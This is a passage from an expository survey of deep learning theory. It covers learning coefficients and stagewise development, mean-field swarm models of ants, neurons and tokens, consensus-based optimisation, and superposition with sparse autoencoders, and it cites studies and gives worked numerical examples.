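Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where the true λ is known, and the estimates were accurate. They then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy, even where the training loss was zero. Nobody knows the true λ for ResNet18, so they only compared estimates between similar training runs.

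### Following the coefficient through training

The free energy formula also suggests why learning might happen in stages. Suppose one region of the weights has λ = 10, and another has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.001. With n examples, the complicated region's total loss is lower by 0.001n, but its complexity penalty is higher by 40 log n. A Bayesian learner's posterior therefore concentrates in the simple region until there are about 530,000 examples, then shifts quite suddenly to the complicated one. These shifts differ from the stages in deep linear networks, which occur because gradient descent slows down near saddles.

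Developmental interpretability is the attempt to find such stages in real networks and work out what the network learned in each. In the best-known study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, which had attention but no feed-forward parts. They estimated the local learning coefficient at many points in training, using 20 random walks of 200 steps for each estimate, and placed a stage boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

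| Training steps | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads start to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads learn to continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

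An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each compute their own proportions for combining tokens. The two kinds of head in the table work together as an "induction circuit". For example, this model splits the surname Dursley into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again after the name has been mentioned, the circuit finds the earlier "D" and raises the probability of "urs", the token that followed it.

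The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random start, which is reasonable evidence that the estimate responds to something real. But the team searched for matching changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and those boundaries depend on how much they smoothed the curve. A stricter test would be to predict the changes in advance. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that a causal link has yet to be established.

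They also estimated λ at weights where the theory doesn't define it, because it is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training usually hasn't reached. The estimates were still stable, and nobody has explained why. During the third stage the estimate fell, whereas λ rises in the theory's standard examples of a switch. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account of these falls as an open problem.

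A second model in the study, with about 50,000 weights, learned to continue simple numerical patterns. The study compared the coefficient with measures of curvature, which missed three of the four stage boundaries. In two of the later stages, the estimated coefficient fell while the model improved on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. Someone watching only the average loss would not have noticed this growing fragility.

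### Susceptibilities

A single number for a whole network can show that something changed but not where, so researchers have started to measure how individual parts respond to particular data. Physicists call a magnet's response to a slightly stronger magnetic field its susceptibility. In singular learning theory, a susceptibility measures how much a quantity attached to one part of the network, such as an attention head, would change if the training data contained slightly more of some pattern. Researchers can estimate it from the random walk around the trained weights, without retraining the network.

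*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculates these responses for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and groups tokens that produce similar ones. It reports 510 groups that people can interpret, ranging from general features of language to patterns specific to the dataset. Of these, 50.8% match features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method for breaking down a network's activations. This agreement is encouraging, but the remaining groups could be discoveries or errors. The groups also stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

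If we know how a change in the data would affect a network's structure, we can look for data that would produce the structure we want. *Patterning* (2026) reports using a small language model's susceptibilities to choose which training examples to give more weight, which made the induction circuit form earlier or later. In another experiment, on balancing parentheses, the researchers influenced which of two algorithms a network learned by targeting the algorithms' learning coefficients. These experiments are better evidence than a matching curve, because the researchers intervened and the network changed. So far they cover only small models and simple tasks.

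### A Bayesian theory of something that isn't Bayesian

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by averaging over all possible weights. In the two-weight network with target 1, a Bayesian learner would spread its probability along the curve ab = 1, whereas gradient descent goes to a single point on the curve. That point depends on the starting weights, not on the volume of good weights nearby.

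Supporters accept that the theorems do not cover ordinary training. Lau and colleagues write that λ has been rigorously shown to affect which solutions a learner favours only in Bayesian learning, though they suspect the same holds for SGD. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to treat Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training, derive predictions from it, and test them on real networks. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 test of this kind, in which both Bayesian learning and SGD jumped between the same kinds of solution in a very small network.

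This is a legitimate way to do science, but it makes the theory's success depend on experiments. *Patterning* assumes that SGD finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. The learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues want would eventually have to derive such an assumption from the training procedure.

Joar Skalse raised a different objection in 2023. Even if training does prefer a low λ, it would be circular to offer this as the reason networks prefer simple functions, because λ measures what is simple for that particular network. Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example with one weight w between 0 and 1:

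f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function that returns its input, and f₂ a huge table of random answers. Suppose a model with parameter w computes f₂ at w = 0 and f₁ at w = 1. Near w = 0, the model's output barely changes as w moves, so the random table has a learning coefficient of λ = 1/16, while the simple function has λ = 1/2. The model is biased towards the random table because its λ is lower.

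They find the example contrived, and suggest that the weights of a real network act more like the code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. If so, λ may agree with a more general notion of simplicity. This has not been proved, but a proof would answer much of Sterkenburg and colleagues' complaint that "simple" depends on the language of description.

### Can anyone check the estimates?

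The true λ of a large transformer is unknown, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent way to check estimates of it. They proved that a certain code for the data is longer than the best possible code by an amount whose main term is λ log n. They also argued, less formally, that a solution with a lower λ should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights, because more of the nearby weights are nearly as good.

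They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and recorded how coarse the rounding could be before the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the relation between this limit and the estimated coefficient was very close to linear, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fits excluded checkpoints outside that range.

The result makes it unlikely that the estimates are meaningless. It also gives some theoretical support to Wilson's use of compressed size as a measure of simplicity. But a rise of 0.5 is large, cutting the typical probability of the correct token by 39%, whereas λ describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true values.

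Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the random walk moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer stayed near the trained solution. A pull toward the trained solution strong enough to prevent this outweighed the effect of the loss, and the estimate then reflected only the pull.

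Ji and colleagues instead sampled only weights that left the predictions almost unchanged. For small movements, ordinary curvature accounted for the loss to within 0.04%, and the higher-order effects that distinguish singular learning theory were tiny. The estimate still measured how many directions the data constrain, which is much of what λ is meant to capture. But it kept growing as they made the count more sensitive, because the curvatures ranged from steep to nearly flat without a gap. In a model like this, it may be more useful to count the directions that matter at a given tolerance than to look for a single true λ.

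### From a number to a mechanism

Two networks can have the same learning coefficient λ and carry out completely different calculations. Hoogland and colleagues accept this and treat λ as a way to detect changes. It can do so without anyone knowing in advance what to look for, but interpreting the changes is a separate task.

Ji and colleagues tested how much the detector helps with that job. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets and had it predict the right closing bracket. Without using any geometry, they identified which 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers perform this task. Removing the information about which brackets were still open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same amount of random information left it at about 60%.

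They then compared each part's geometry with the damage caused by removing it. At the end of training, the parts' ranking by estimated coefficient agreed fairly well with their ranking by damage (correlation 0.64). During training, changes in a simpler measure, each part's total curvature, had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced each part's damage with the median for the whole model. Total curvature therefore mostly tracked when the model changed, and indicated much less about which part was responsible.

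A count of constrained directions was more specific to each part, but it barely tracked the growing importance of the 26 parts that handle brackets. Those parts mostly grew stronger in directions that the data already constrained, which does not raise the count. The correlation at the end of training was 0.64. It was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues had not identified which parts handle brackets there.

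## Swarm models of neurons, tokens and data

Ji and colleagues started from a trained model and looked for the parts that mattered to one task. Theorists who use swarm models start from the parts and try to work out what the whole group will do. A swarm model consists of many simple units that move in response to one another, without central control. The standard examples are flocks of birds and colonies of ants, but the neurons in a wide layer and the tokens in a transformer also fit this definition.

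### Ants with antennae

Ants can walk in orderly lanes without a leader or a plan. Oscar de Wit, then a PhD student at Cambridge, looked for the simplest mathematical model that produces lanes, together with his supervisor Maria Bruna and the researcher Ulrich Dobramysl. Bruna, Burger and de Wit (2024), in *Lane formation and aggregation spots in a model for ants*, describe each ant by a position X and a heading φ. These follow two stochastic differential equations, which are rules for continuous change that include random noise:

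dX = v e(φ) dt + noise

dφ = k n(φ)·∇c(X + ℓe(φ)) dt + noise

Here e(φ) is an arrow of length 1 pointing ahead of the ant, n(φ) is one pointing to its left, and v is its speed. The ants give off a scent called pheromone, with concentration c, and ∇c points in the direction where c rises fastest. The number k sets how strongly the ants respond. The first equation describes the ant's forward motion, and the second describes how it turns towards the side with more pheromone. The ant measures the pheromone at a distance ℓ in front of its body, where its antennae would be. In the model, the pheromone spreads so fast that its concentration depends only on where the ants are now, so they can't follow an old trail.

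The antenna length ℓ affects whether ants follow a trail or crowd around it. Suppose the pheromone is strongest along a line running north, and an ant on that line is heading slightly east of north. If ℓ is zero, the ant measures the pheromone at the crest, where the concentration has no slope, so it walks off the line. The concentration now rises due west, and the ant turns to face that way. Ants that keep turning towards the crest end up crowded around it. If ℓ is greater than zero, the antennae are already east of the line, so the ant turns back towards north at once and keeps walking along the line.

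In simulations of eight ants, the ants collapsed into stationary clusters without antennae but formed a group that kept moving with antennae.

### Deriving a mean-field limit

Simulating every ant in a large colony takes a lot of computation. A mean-field limit replaces the ants with a single probability density ρ, which gives the chance of finding an ant at each position and heading. The derivation is easier to follow for N identical particles on a line. Suppose each particle i has a velocity equal to the average of K(xᵢ − xⱼ) over all particles j, where K describes how one particle pushes another and K(0) is zero. Random noise also moves each particle, and by itself would give its position a variance of 2Dt after time t.

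1. Start with the joint density of all N positions. For 1,000 particles, this is a function of 1,000 variables.
2. Average over the positions of every particle except the first. This leaves a density ρ₁(x) for one particle, which changes because of the noise and the other particles' pushes.
3. The pushes depend on where the other particles are likely to be when the first is at x, which is given by the density for pairs, ρ₂(x, y). The N − 1 other particles are identical, so together they contribute ((N − 1)/N)∫K(x − y)ρ₂(x, y)dy.
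4. The equation for ρ₁ therefore contains ρ₂. The equation for ρ₂ contains the density for triples, and so on, so we can't solve any of them separately.
5. Assume that any two particles become independent as N goes to infinity, so that ρ₂(x, y) = ρ(x)ρ(y). Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos. The fraction (N − 1)/N becomes 1, and the equation contains only ρ:

∂ρ/∂t = D ∂²ρ/∂x² − ∂/∂x[ρ(x)∫K(x − y)ρ(y)dy]

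The fifth step is the risky one. We can check it exactly if every particle attracts every other with a strength equal to their distance, so that K(x − y) = −(x − y), and they all start at zero. In the limit, ρ settles into a bell curve with variance D, centred on zero. With N particles, after the first few units of time, the correlation between any two of them is (2t − 1)/(N + 2t − 1). At t = 10, this is 66% for 10 particles but only 1.9% for 1,000, so independence is a good assumption for the larger swarm. By t = 1,000, the correlation has reached 67% in the larger swarm too, because the whole group has drifted away from zero, and the limiting density does not include this drift. A mean-field limit can therefore be accurate for a given length of time if N is large enough, and still fail later.

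Bruna and colleagues follow the same steps for the ants but assume propagation of chaos rather than proving it. Their density has three variables, two for position and one for heading. They store it on a grid of 31 × 31 positions and 21 headings, which takes 20,181 numbers regardless of the colony's size.

The grid calculations showed that antennae alone aren't enough to produce lanes. With the same antennae and response to pheromone, ants moving at a speed of 1.5 (in the model's units) gathered in a spot, while ants moving at 3.5 formed a two-way lane. At 2.5, the colony formed either a spot or a lane, depending on its random starting arrangement.

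In *Existence of spot and lane stationary solutions*, Rakotomalala and de Wit (2026) have since proved that steady spots and lanes both exist in a slightly simplified version of the equation. When the antennae are short, the first spots to appear are stable and the lanes are not. The simulations suggest that longer antennae make the lanes stable, but they have yet to prove this.

In *Could ants lead us to new methods in data science?*, a magazine article about de Wit's research, Thomas (2023) writes that self-organising systems such as ant colonies "may one day" help people find information hidden in large datasets. Thomas gives this claim one sentence and describes no method. De Wit makes a more modest claim in the article, that modelling ants requires new mathematics, which people can also use to study other systems with interesting collective behaviour. Deep learning theorists were already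 using mean-field limits by then, but they had not taken them from research on ants.

### Neurons as particles

In the rich limit of a network with one hidden layer, the output is the average of what its neurons contribute. If wⱼ stands for all the weights into and out of neuron j, and g(x; wⱼ) for its contribution, then f(x) = (1/n)Σg(x; wⱼ). With a squared-error loss and a learning rate that grows in proportion to n, gradient descent moves neuron i with velocity

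average over the examples of (y − f(x))∇g(x; wᵢ)

where y is the target and ∇ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. The term with y pulls the neuron towards weights that reproduce the target. The term with f(x) pushes it away from weights that repeat what the network already computes. Because f(x) is an average over all the neurons, this is the same kind of interaction as in the derivation above. The error y − f(x) plays the part of the pheromone, since all the neurons contribute to it and it is the only way they affect one another.

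Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, replaced the neurons with a density that evolves during training. Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden did similar work that year, as did Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) extended the approach to networks with more layers.

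Describing a network by its density ρ restores some of the convexity that deep networks lack. The two-weight network fits its example with weights of 1.25 and 0.8, or of 0.5 and 2, but not with the average of the two pairs. If half of the neurons in a wide network have the first pair of weights and half have the second, however, the output is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is correct. Mixing two densities that fit the data perfectly always gives another that does, because the output is linear in ρ. This linearity also makes the squared-error loss a convex function of ρ.

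Training can still get stuck, because gradient descent can't mix densities freely and only moves each neuron a short way at a time. For example, if both weights of every neuron start at zero, no neuron moves. In 2018, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach studied the infinite-width limit with neurons that start well spread out over all directions. They proved that, under some technical conditions, if the density converges, its limit has the lowest possible loss. Few other general results explain why training a nonlinear network can avoid bad solutions while its features change. The theorem gives no practical estimate of how many neurons are enough or how long training will take, and it covers only the training loss, not performance on new data.

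Taking the limit also saves much less work for neurons than for ants. A neuron that takes in a cropped CIFAR-10 photograph has 2,352 incoming weights and at least one outgoing weight. A grid with ten values for each weight would have at least 10²³⁵³ points, so nobody can calculate the density as Bruna and colleagues did. The practical way to approximate it is to train a wide network, the system the density was supposed to simplify.

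### Tokens on a sphere

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats the tokens of a text as the particles. Each token's list of numbers is a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer moves the points, so depth corresponds to time. Transformers repeatedly rescale the lists to stop them growing, a step called layer normalisation. In the paper's model, this keeps every point on a sphere of radius 1.

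Attention moves token i towards a weighted average of all the tokens. The proportion that comes from token j is

Aᵢⱼ = e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(β xᵢ·xₖ)

where xᵢ·xⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two tokens. If β is zero, all the proportions are equal. A larger β gives more weight to tokens that are close together.

With only two tokens, we can work out the motion by hand. Let φ now be the angle between them. The first token draws on itself in proportion e^β and on the second in proportion e^(β cos φ). Its pull on itself points straight out of the sphere, so normalisation cancels it. The part of the other pull that lies along the sphere has length sin φ. Both tokens move towards each other in this way, so the angle closes at a speed of

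2 sin φ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos φ)))

At 90°, this is 2/(1 + e^β). The table gives speeds in radians per unit of time.

| β | Closing speed at 90° | Closing speed at 20° | Time to close from 90° to 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.29 | 17 |

Raising β from 0 to 5 makes distant tokens approach each other about 75 times more slowly but has little effect on tokens that are already close.

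With more tokens, all of them usually end up in a single cluster. Suppose they all start in the northern half of the sphere. Every other token is at least as far north as the one nearest the equator, so their pull can't move it south. The lowest latitude therefore never falls, and Geshkovski and colleagues prove that all the tokens eventually meet. Tokens placed at random will lie in some half of the sphere with probability 1 if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues also cite other researchers' proofs that the result holds for any number of tokens in three or more dimensions, for almost every starting arrangement.

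A language model would be useless if all its tokens merged, because it could no longer distinguish between them. Geshkovski and colleagues suggest that real models stop long before that point. In their simulations, the tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then took a very long time to merge. The speeds for β = 5 show why this can happen, though in 2023 Geshkovski and colleagues could not prove it in general. According to *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025), later papers have studied these long-lived clusters mathematically.

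*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) studies the kind of attention that chatbots use, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. It proves that tokens still cluster and describes groups of clusters that last for a very long time. With two tokens, only the second moves, so the angle between them closes half as fast as it would if both moved.

### How realistic the token model is

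Most of these theorems depend on large simplifications:

- The model has one attention head per layer and no feed-forward parts. Geshkovski and colleagues call the feed-forward parts critically important in practice but beyond their current methods.
- Every layer is identical, and the number of layers has no limit.
- A real transformer uses trained tables of weights, called the query and key matrices, to transform tokens before comparing them. Another, the value matrix, transforms what one token passes to another. The model usually replaces all three with the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

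In the ant model, moving the point of measurement slightly forward was enough to turn some spots into lanes, which shows the risk of leaving details out. Small changes also matter for tokens. If the value matrix reverses the sign of everything it passes on, tokens repel each other and spread out. The argument about the northern half of the sphere holds for any query and key matrices, but it needs the value matrix to be the identity. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) leaves out normalisation, and its tokens, after rescaling, gather towards the corners of a many-sided solid instead of a single point.

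Geshkovski and colleagues compared their model with ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained language model. They gave ALBERT one random paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the angles between tokens after each layer. More and more pairs of tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the text passed through the 24 layers, and the clustering increased further when they ran the text through 48. Other researchers have reported that tokens become too alike in some trained transformers, a problem they call oversmoothing or rank collapse.

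So clustering also occurs outside the simplified equations. But ALBERT is a favourable test because, like the model and unlike most transformers, it uses the same weights in every layer. The single paragraph also shows only that clusters form, and doesn't test whether the model predicts how fast they form or which tokens join which cluster. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) examines how training may work against clustering.

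### Swarms that sort data

Some researchers have built swarms to analyse data directly, which is closer to what Thomas had in mind. Alfred Ultsch's DataBots are simulated agents that each carry one data point around a grid. They move towards agents with similar data, so groups of similar points form without anyone defining the groups in advance. Pswarm, which Ultsch later developed with Michael Thrun, works similarly. Its agents first respond to others over a wide area, then over smaller and smaller ones.

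Thrun and Ultsch reported that, when nothing was known about the data beforehand, a clustering method based on Pswarm could do better than several common methods, including k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a few centres. Their benchmarks were mostly artificial datasets built to be difficult, so the results are encouraging for data with awkwardly shaped groups, but independent tests on ordinary data would be better evidence. A good clustering method could help people explore a network's activations, though it wouldn't explain how the network produced them.

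### Swarms that look for a minimum

Swarms can also search for the lowest point of a loss. In particle swarm optimisation, an older method, agents move towards the best points found so far. *Leveraging Memory Effects and Gradient Information in Consensus-Based Optimization* (2022) cites several papers that connect it to consensus-based optimisation, a method that is easier to analyse. Each agent has its own setting of the weights, wᵢ, and calculates only the loss there, without a gradient. All the agents then move towards a weighted average m of their positions, in which an agent with loss L has weight e^(−αL):

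dwᵢ = −(wᵢ − m)dt + σ|wᵢ − m| × noise

Suppose three agents have losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. With α = 1, the best agent gets 48% of the total weight, and with α = 10 it gets 98%. The noise shrinks as an agent approaches m, so agents far from m explore more widely than those close to it.

*Consensus-Based Optimization Methods Converge Globally* (2021) proves that the swarm can find the global minimum of a nonconvex loss. The proof applies to the mean-field limit, with infinitely many agents, and needs further assumptions. A similar theorem in *Constrained Consensus-Based Optimization and Numerical Heuristics for the Few Particle Regime* (2024) requires the loss to have only one global minimum, rise fast enough around it, and stay clearly above it farther away.

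Neural networks violate the first of these assumptions. *Consensus based optimization with memory effects* (2023) explains that with two global minima, the average m may fall between them, however large α is. The two-weight network without its ReLU fits the target 1 with weights of (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If half the agents are at each solution, m is (0, 0), where the output is zero. Any network with a hidden layer has many equivalent solutions, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged.

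Real swarms are also finite, so the mean-field limit only approximates them. *Consensus based optimization with memory effects* gives an error of order 1/N for this approximation with N agents, under suitable conditions. *A modified Consensus-Based Optimization model* (2025) notes that a finite swarm settles at a random point, whereas the limit settles at a fixed one. *CB$^2$O* (2024) advises against a very large α when there are few agents, even though the theorems seem to favor it. A likely reason is that nearly all the weight then goes to one agent, so m is no longer an average over many.

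Large networks cause two more problems. If the noise acts equally in all d directions, it increases an agent's squared distance from a fixed m at a rate of dσ², while the pull towards m reduces it at a rate of 2. The agents therefore come together only if σ² is less than 2/d. With a million weights, σ must be below about 0.0014, so the agents explore very little. Researchers have designed versions that avoid this by scaling the noise separately in each direction.

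The other problem is that a swarm of 1,000 agents needs 1,000 copies of the network and has to run all of them at every step, while backpropagation needs only one copy. Convergence theorems don't offset the extra memory and computation, and they are no substitute for a benchmark against gradient descent. Consensus-based optimisation looks more useful for problems with fewer variables, or where gradients are unavailable.

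"Swarm learning" lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling patients' records. Despite its name, it is a method for protecting privacy rather than a theory of how networks work.

### What swarm models have explained so far

Swarm models have helped most in explaining training. By treating neurons as particles, theorists derived the rich limit and proved that training can reach the lowest loss while the neurons' features change. Neither result predicts how well a particular finite network will perform on new data.

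The token model offers a plausible reason why repeated attention makes tokens more alike. It describes this general tendency but doesn't explain what a particular model computes. Two trained transformers with the same architecture differ only in their weights, and most of the clustering theorems replace the attention weights with the identity matrix and omit the rest.

Mean-field limits also assume that the units are interchangeable and that each has only a tiny effect on the others. That is reasonable for ants, but Ji and colleagues traced bracket matching in Pythia-1B to 26 of the model's 144 parts. Explaining how the model matches brackets requires knowing which parts those are, and a density that treats all parts alike would lose that information.

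Swarm models have contributed least to the question of guarantees. Their theorems mostly concern infinitely many particles, unlimited time or almost every starting point. Even when a theorem covers a particular input, it may be of no practical use. For example, two tokens 179° apart will eventually meet, but with β = 5 the angle between them initially shrinks by only about 0.0001° per unit of time. If each layer counts as one unit, they will still be almost exactly opposite each other after 24 layers.

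## What a network's internal activity represents

Explaining how Pythia-1B matches brackets requires finding out what information its parts hold and how later parts use it. Most attempts start from the activations. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, these include a list of 1,600 numbers that each layer passes on for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions and look for meaning in its position.

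### Features as directions

Anthropic's researchers base their study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent meaningful concepts, called features, as directions in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer can represent more of these features than it has dimensions.

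According to the first hypothesis, the activations h are a sum x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, where each f is an arrow of length 1 and each x measures how strongly that feature is present. Suppose that (0.6, 0.8) stands for "in French" and (0.8, −0.6) for "about food". A text with strengths of 2 and 1 has activations of (2, 1). Multiplying these by the first arrow, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, the strength of "in French". The second arrow gives 1, the strength of "about food", in the same way. This method recovers both strengths exactly because the two arrows are perpendicular.

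The hypothesis is plausible because a neuron begins by calculating this kind of weighted sum, so it can read off a direction in one step. Researchers can test a proposed direction with a probe, a linear formula that predicts some property of the input from the activations. They can also add a multiple of the arrow to the activations and watch how the output changes. The second test is better evidence of how the network produces its output, because a probe might be able to predict the hospital from the pneumonia network's activations even if the diagnosis did not depend on the hospital.

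### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies a small network that must compress its inputs into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features and each column of W is the vector that represents one feature in the narrow layer. These vectors can point to the corners of a regular polygon, such as a pentagon for five features in two dimensions.

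Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart. If they have length 1, a feature of strength 1 adds cos 72°, or 0.31, to the reading for each neighbour. It adds cos 144°, or −0.81, to the readings for the other two features, but the ReLU removes negative totals. A negative bias can remove the 0.31 as well. With arrows of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the network restores any single feature of strength 1 perfectly. Two features at once cause trouble:

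| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow in the direction of feature 2, so the network misses both features and falsely detects feature 2.

These mistakes matter little if the features are rare. Suppose each feature is present independently 1% of the time. A network that represents two features with perpendicular arrows and ignores the other three has an average squared error of about 0.03. The pentagon's error is about 0.0013, because two features occur together in only about one in a thousand inputs. But the pentagon's error grows roughly with the square of the features' frequency, so its advantage disappears once the features are common.

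More dimensions leave much more room for nearly perpendicular arrows. Among ten billion random arrows in 10,000 dimensions, almost certainly every pair is within 6° of perpendicular. The number of features that can be present at once is more limited. If 100 features of strength 1 are present, they disturb the reading for any other by about √(100/10,000), or 0.1. With 10,000 present, the disturbance is about 1, as large as the signal.

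### Undoing superposition

Mathematicians already had a theory for part of this problem. In the 2000s, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a much smaller set of measurements if most of the numbers are zero. It helps MRI scanners produce images faster.

The pentagon shows how sparsity makes recovery possible. The arrow for feature 1 is also 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours' arrows, so the same activations have at least two descriptions, with total strengths of 1 and 3.24. Choosing the smaller total gives the right answer here. In general, let μ be the largest cosine between any two arrows, ignoring signs. If an activation is a combination of fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) arrows, no other description uses as few, and minimising the total strength finds it. For the pentagon this limit is 1.1, so this guarantee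 covers one feature but not two, in line with the table. The bound is pessimistic for larger spaces. With random arrows, about 1,800 dimensions are typically enough to recover which 100 of a million features are present.

Compressed sensing assumes that we know the arrows, and for a trained network we don't. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them. It is a second network, with one hidden layer that is usually much wider than the list of activations it receives. It turns the activations h into feature strengths z = ReLU(Ah + c), then tries to rebuild h as Dz + d. The columns of D are the arrows, and people call the whole set a dictionary. Training lowers

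|h − (Dz + d)|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and extracted many features that people could interpret. Anthropic's later study of Claude 3 Sonnet used dictionaries with up to 34 million entries. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so that entry, at least, affected what the model did.

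### Problems with the dictionaries

A dictionary that captured everything in a layer could replace its activations without harming the model. In practice, such replacements have made models much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. He thought many people missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale. When Kaplan's group made a model ten times larger, its loss fell by about 16%, so by that measure a 19% rise in loss cancels the gain from a tenfold increase in size. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed but replied that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for the conversion, and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway.

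The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns also depends on its random starting weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. Theorems on dictionary learning guarantee a unique answer, up to the order and scale of the arrows, if there are enough examples and each is a sparse enough combination of fixed arrows. The low overlap suggests that these conditions do not hold for language models, or that training is not finding the best dictionary.

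A larger dictionary often splits a feature into several narrower ones, so there may be no correct number of features to find. Even transformers with random weights yield features that score well on common automated measures of interpretability, perhaps because much of the structure comes from the data. A good score alone therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

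These results are harder to judge because people don't agree on what a feature is. If a feature is defined as a direction, every direction is a feature. Defining it as a concept that people understand excludes anything networks use that people have no word for. Elhage's group suggested defining it as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, but then a claim about the network being studied depends on another network that may not exist.

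Some researchers break a network's weights into parts instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests this on the toy network from the last section, where, unlike in a large model, the correct parts are known. They are the individual columns of W, because the network uses a column only when the matching feature is present. For any given input, removing the columns for absent features has little effect on the output.

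### Several explanations for one network

Better tools might not lead everyone to the same explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability on logical functions and networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and finds that the standards do not pick out a single one. One common strategy is to isolate a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, but different circuits reproduced the same behaviour. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for matching activations, and this also gave several answers, because different algorithms fitted the same network.

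The earlier formula for "one or the other but not both", ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how this can happen:

| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the first neuron counts the ones, the second detects "both", and the output is the count minus twice "both". Another is that the network computes "at least one" and subtracts "both" from it. The first neuron minus the second equals "at least one" in every row. Intervening on the network doesn't show which explanation is right. If we set both neurons to 1, a combination that never occurs naturally, both explanations correctly predict an output of −1, the first as 1 − 2 and the second as 0 − 1.

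This network's hidden activations are identical for "only the first input" and "only the second input," so we can rule out the explanation that it detects the two cases separately and combines them. Another network could in principle work that way.

For some purposes, either of the two explanations above is enough, because both correctly predict the output and what will happen when we change a neuron. People who want to know whether a chatbot is "really" reasoning about deception also need a definition of what they are looking for. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field needs a clearer account of what the units of computation in a network are. It attributes most of the confusion to decisions about where a circuit begins and ends, which can look like implementation details.

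### The case for reading neurons directly

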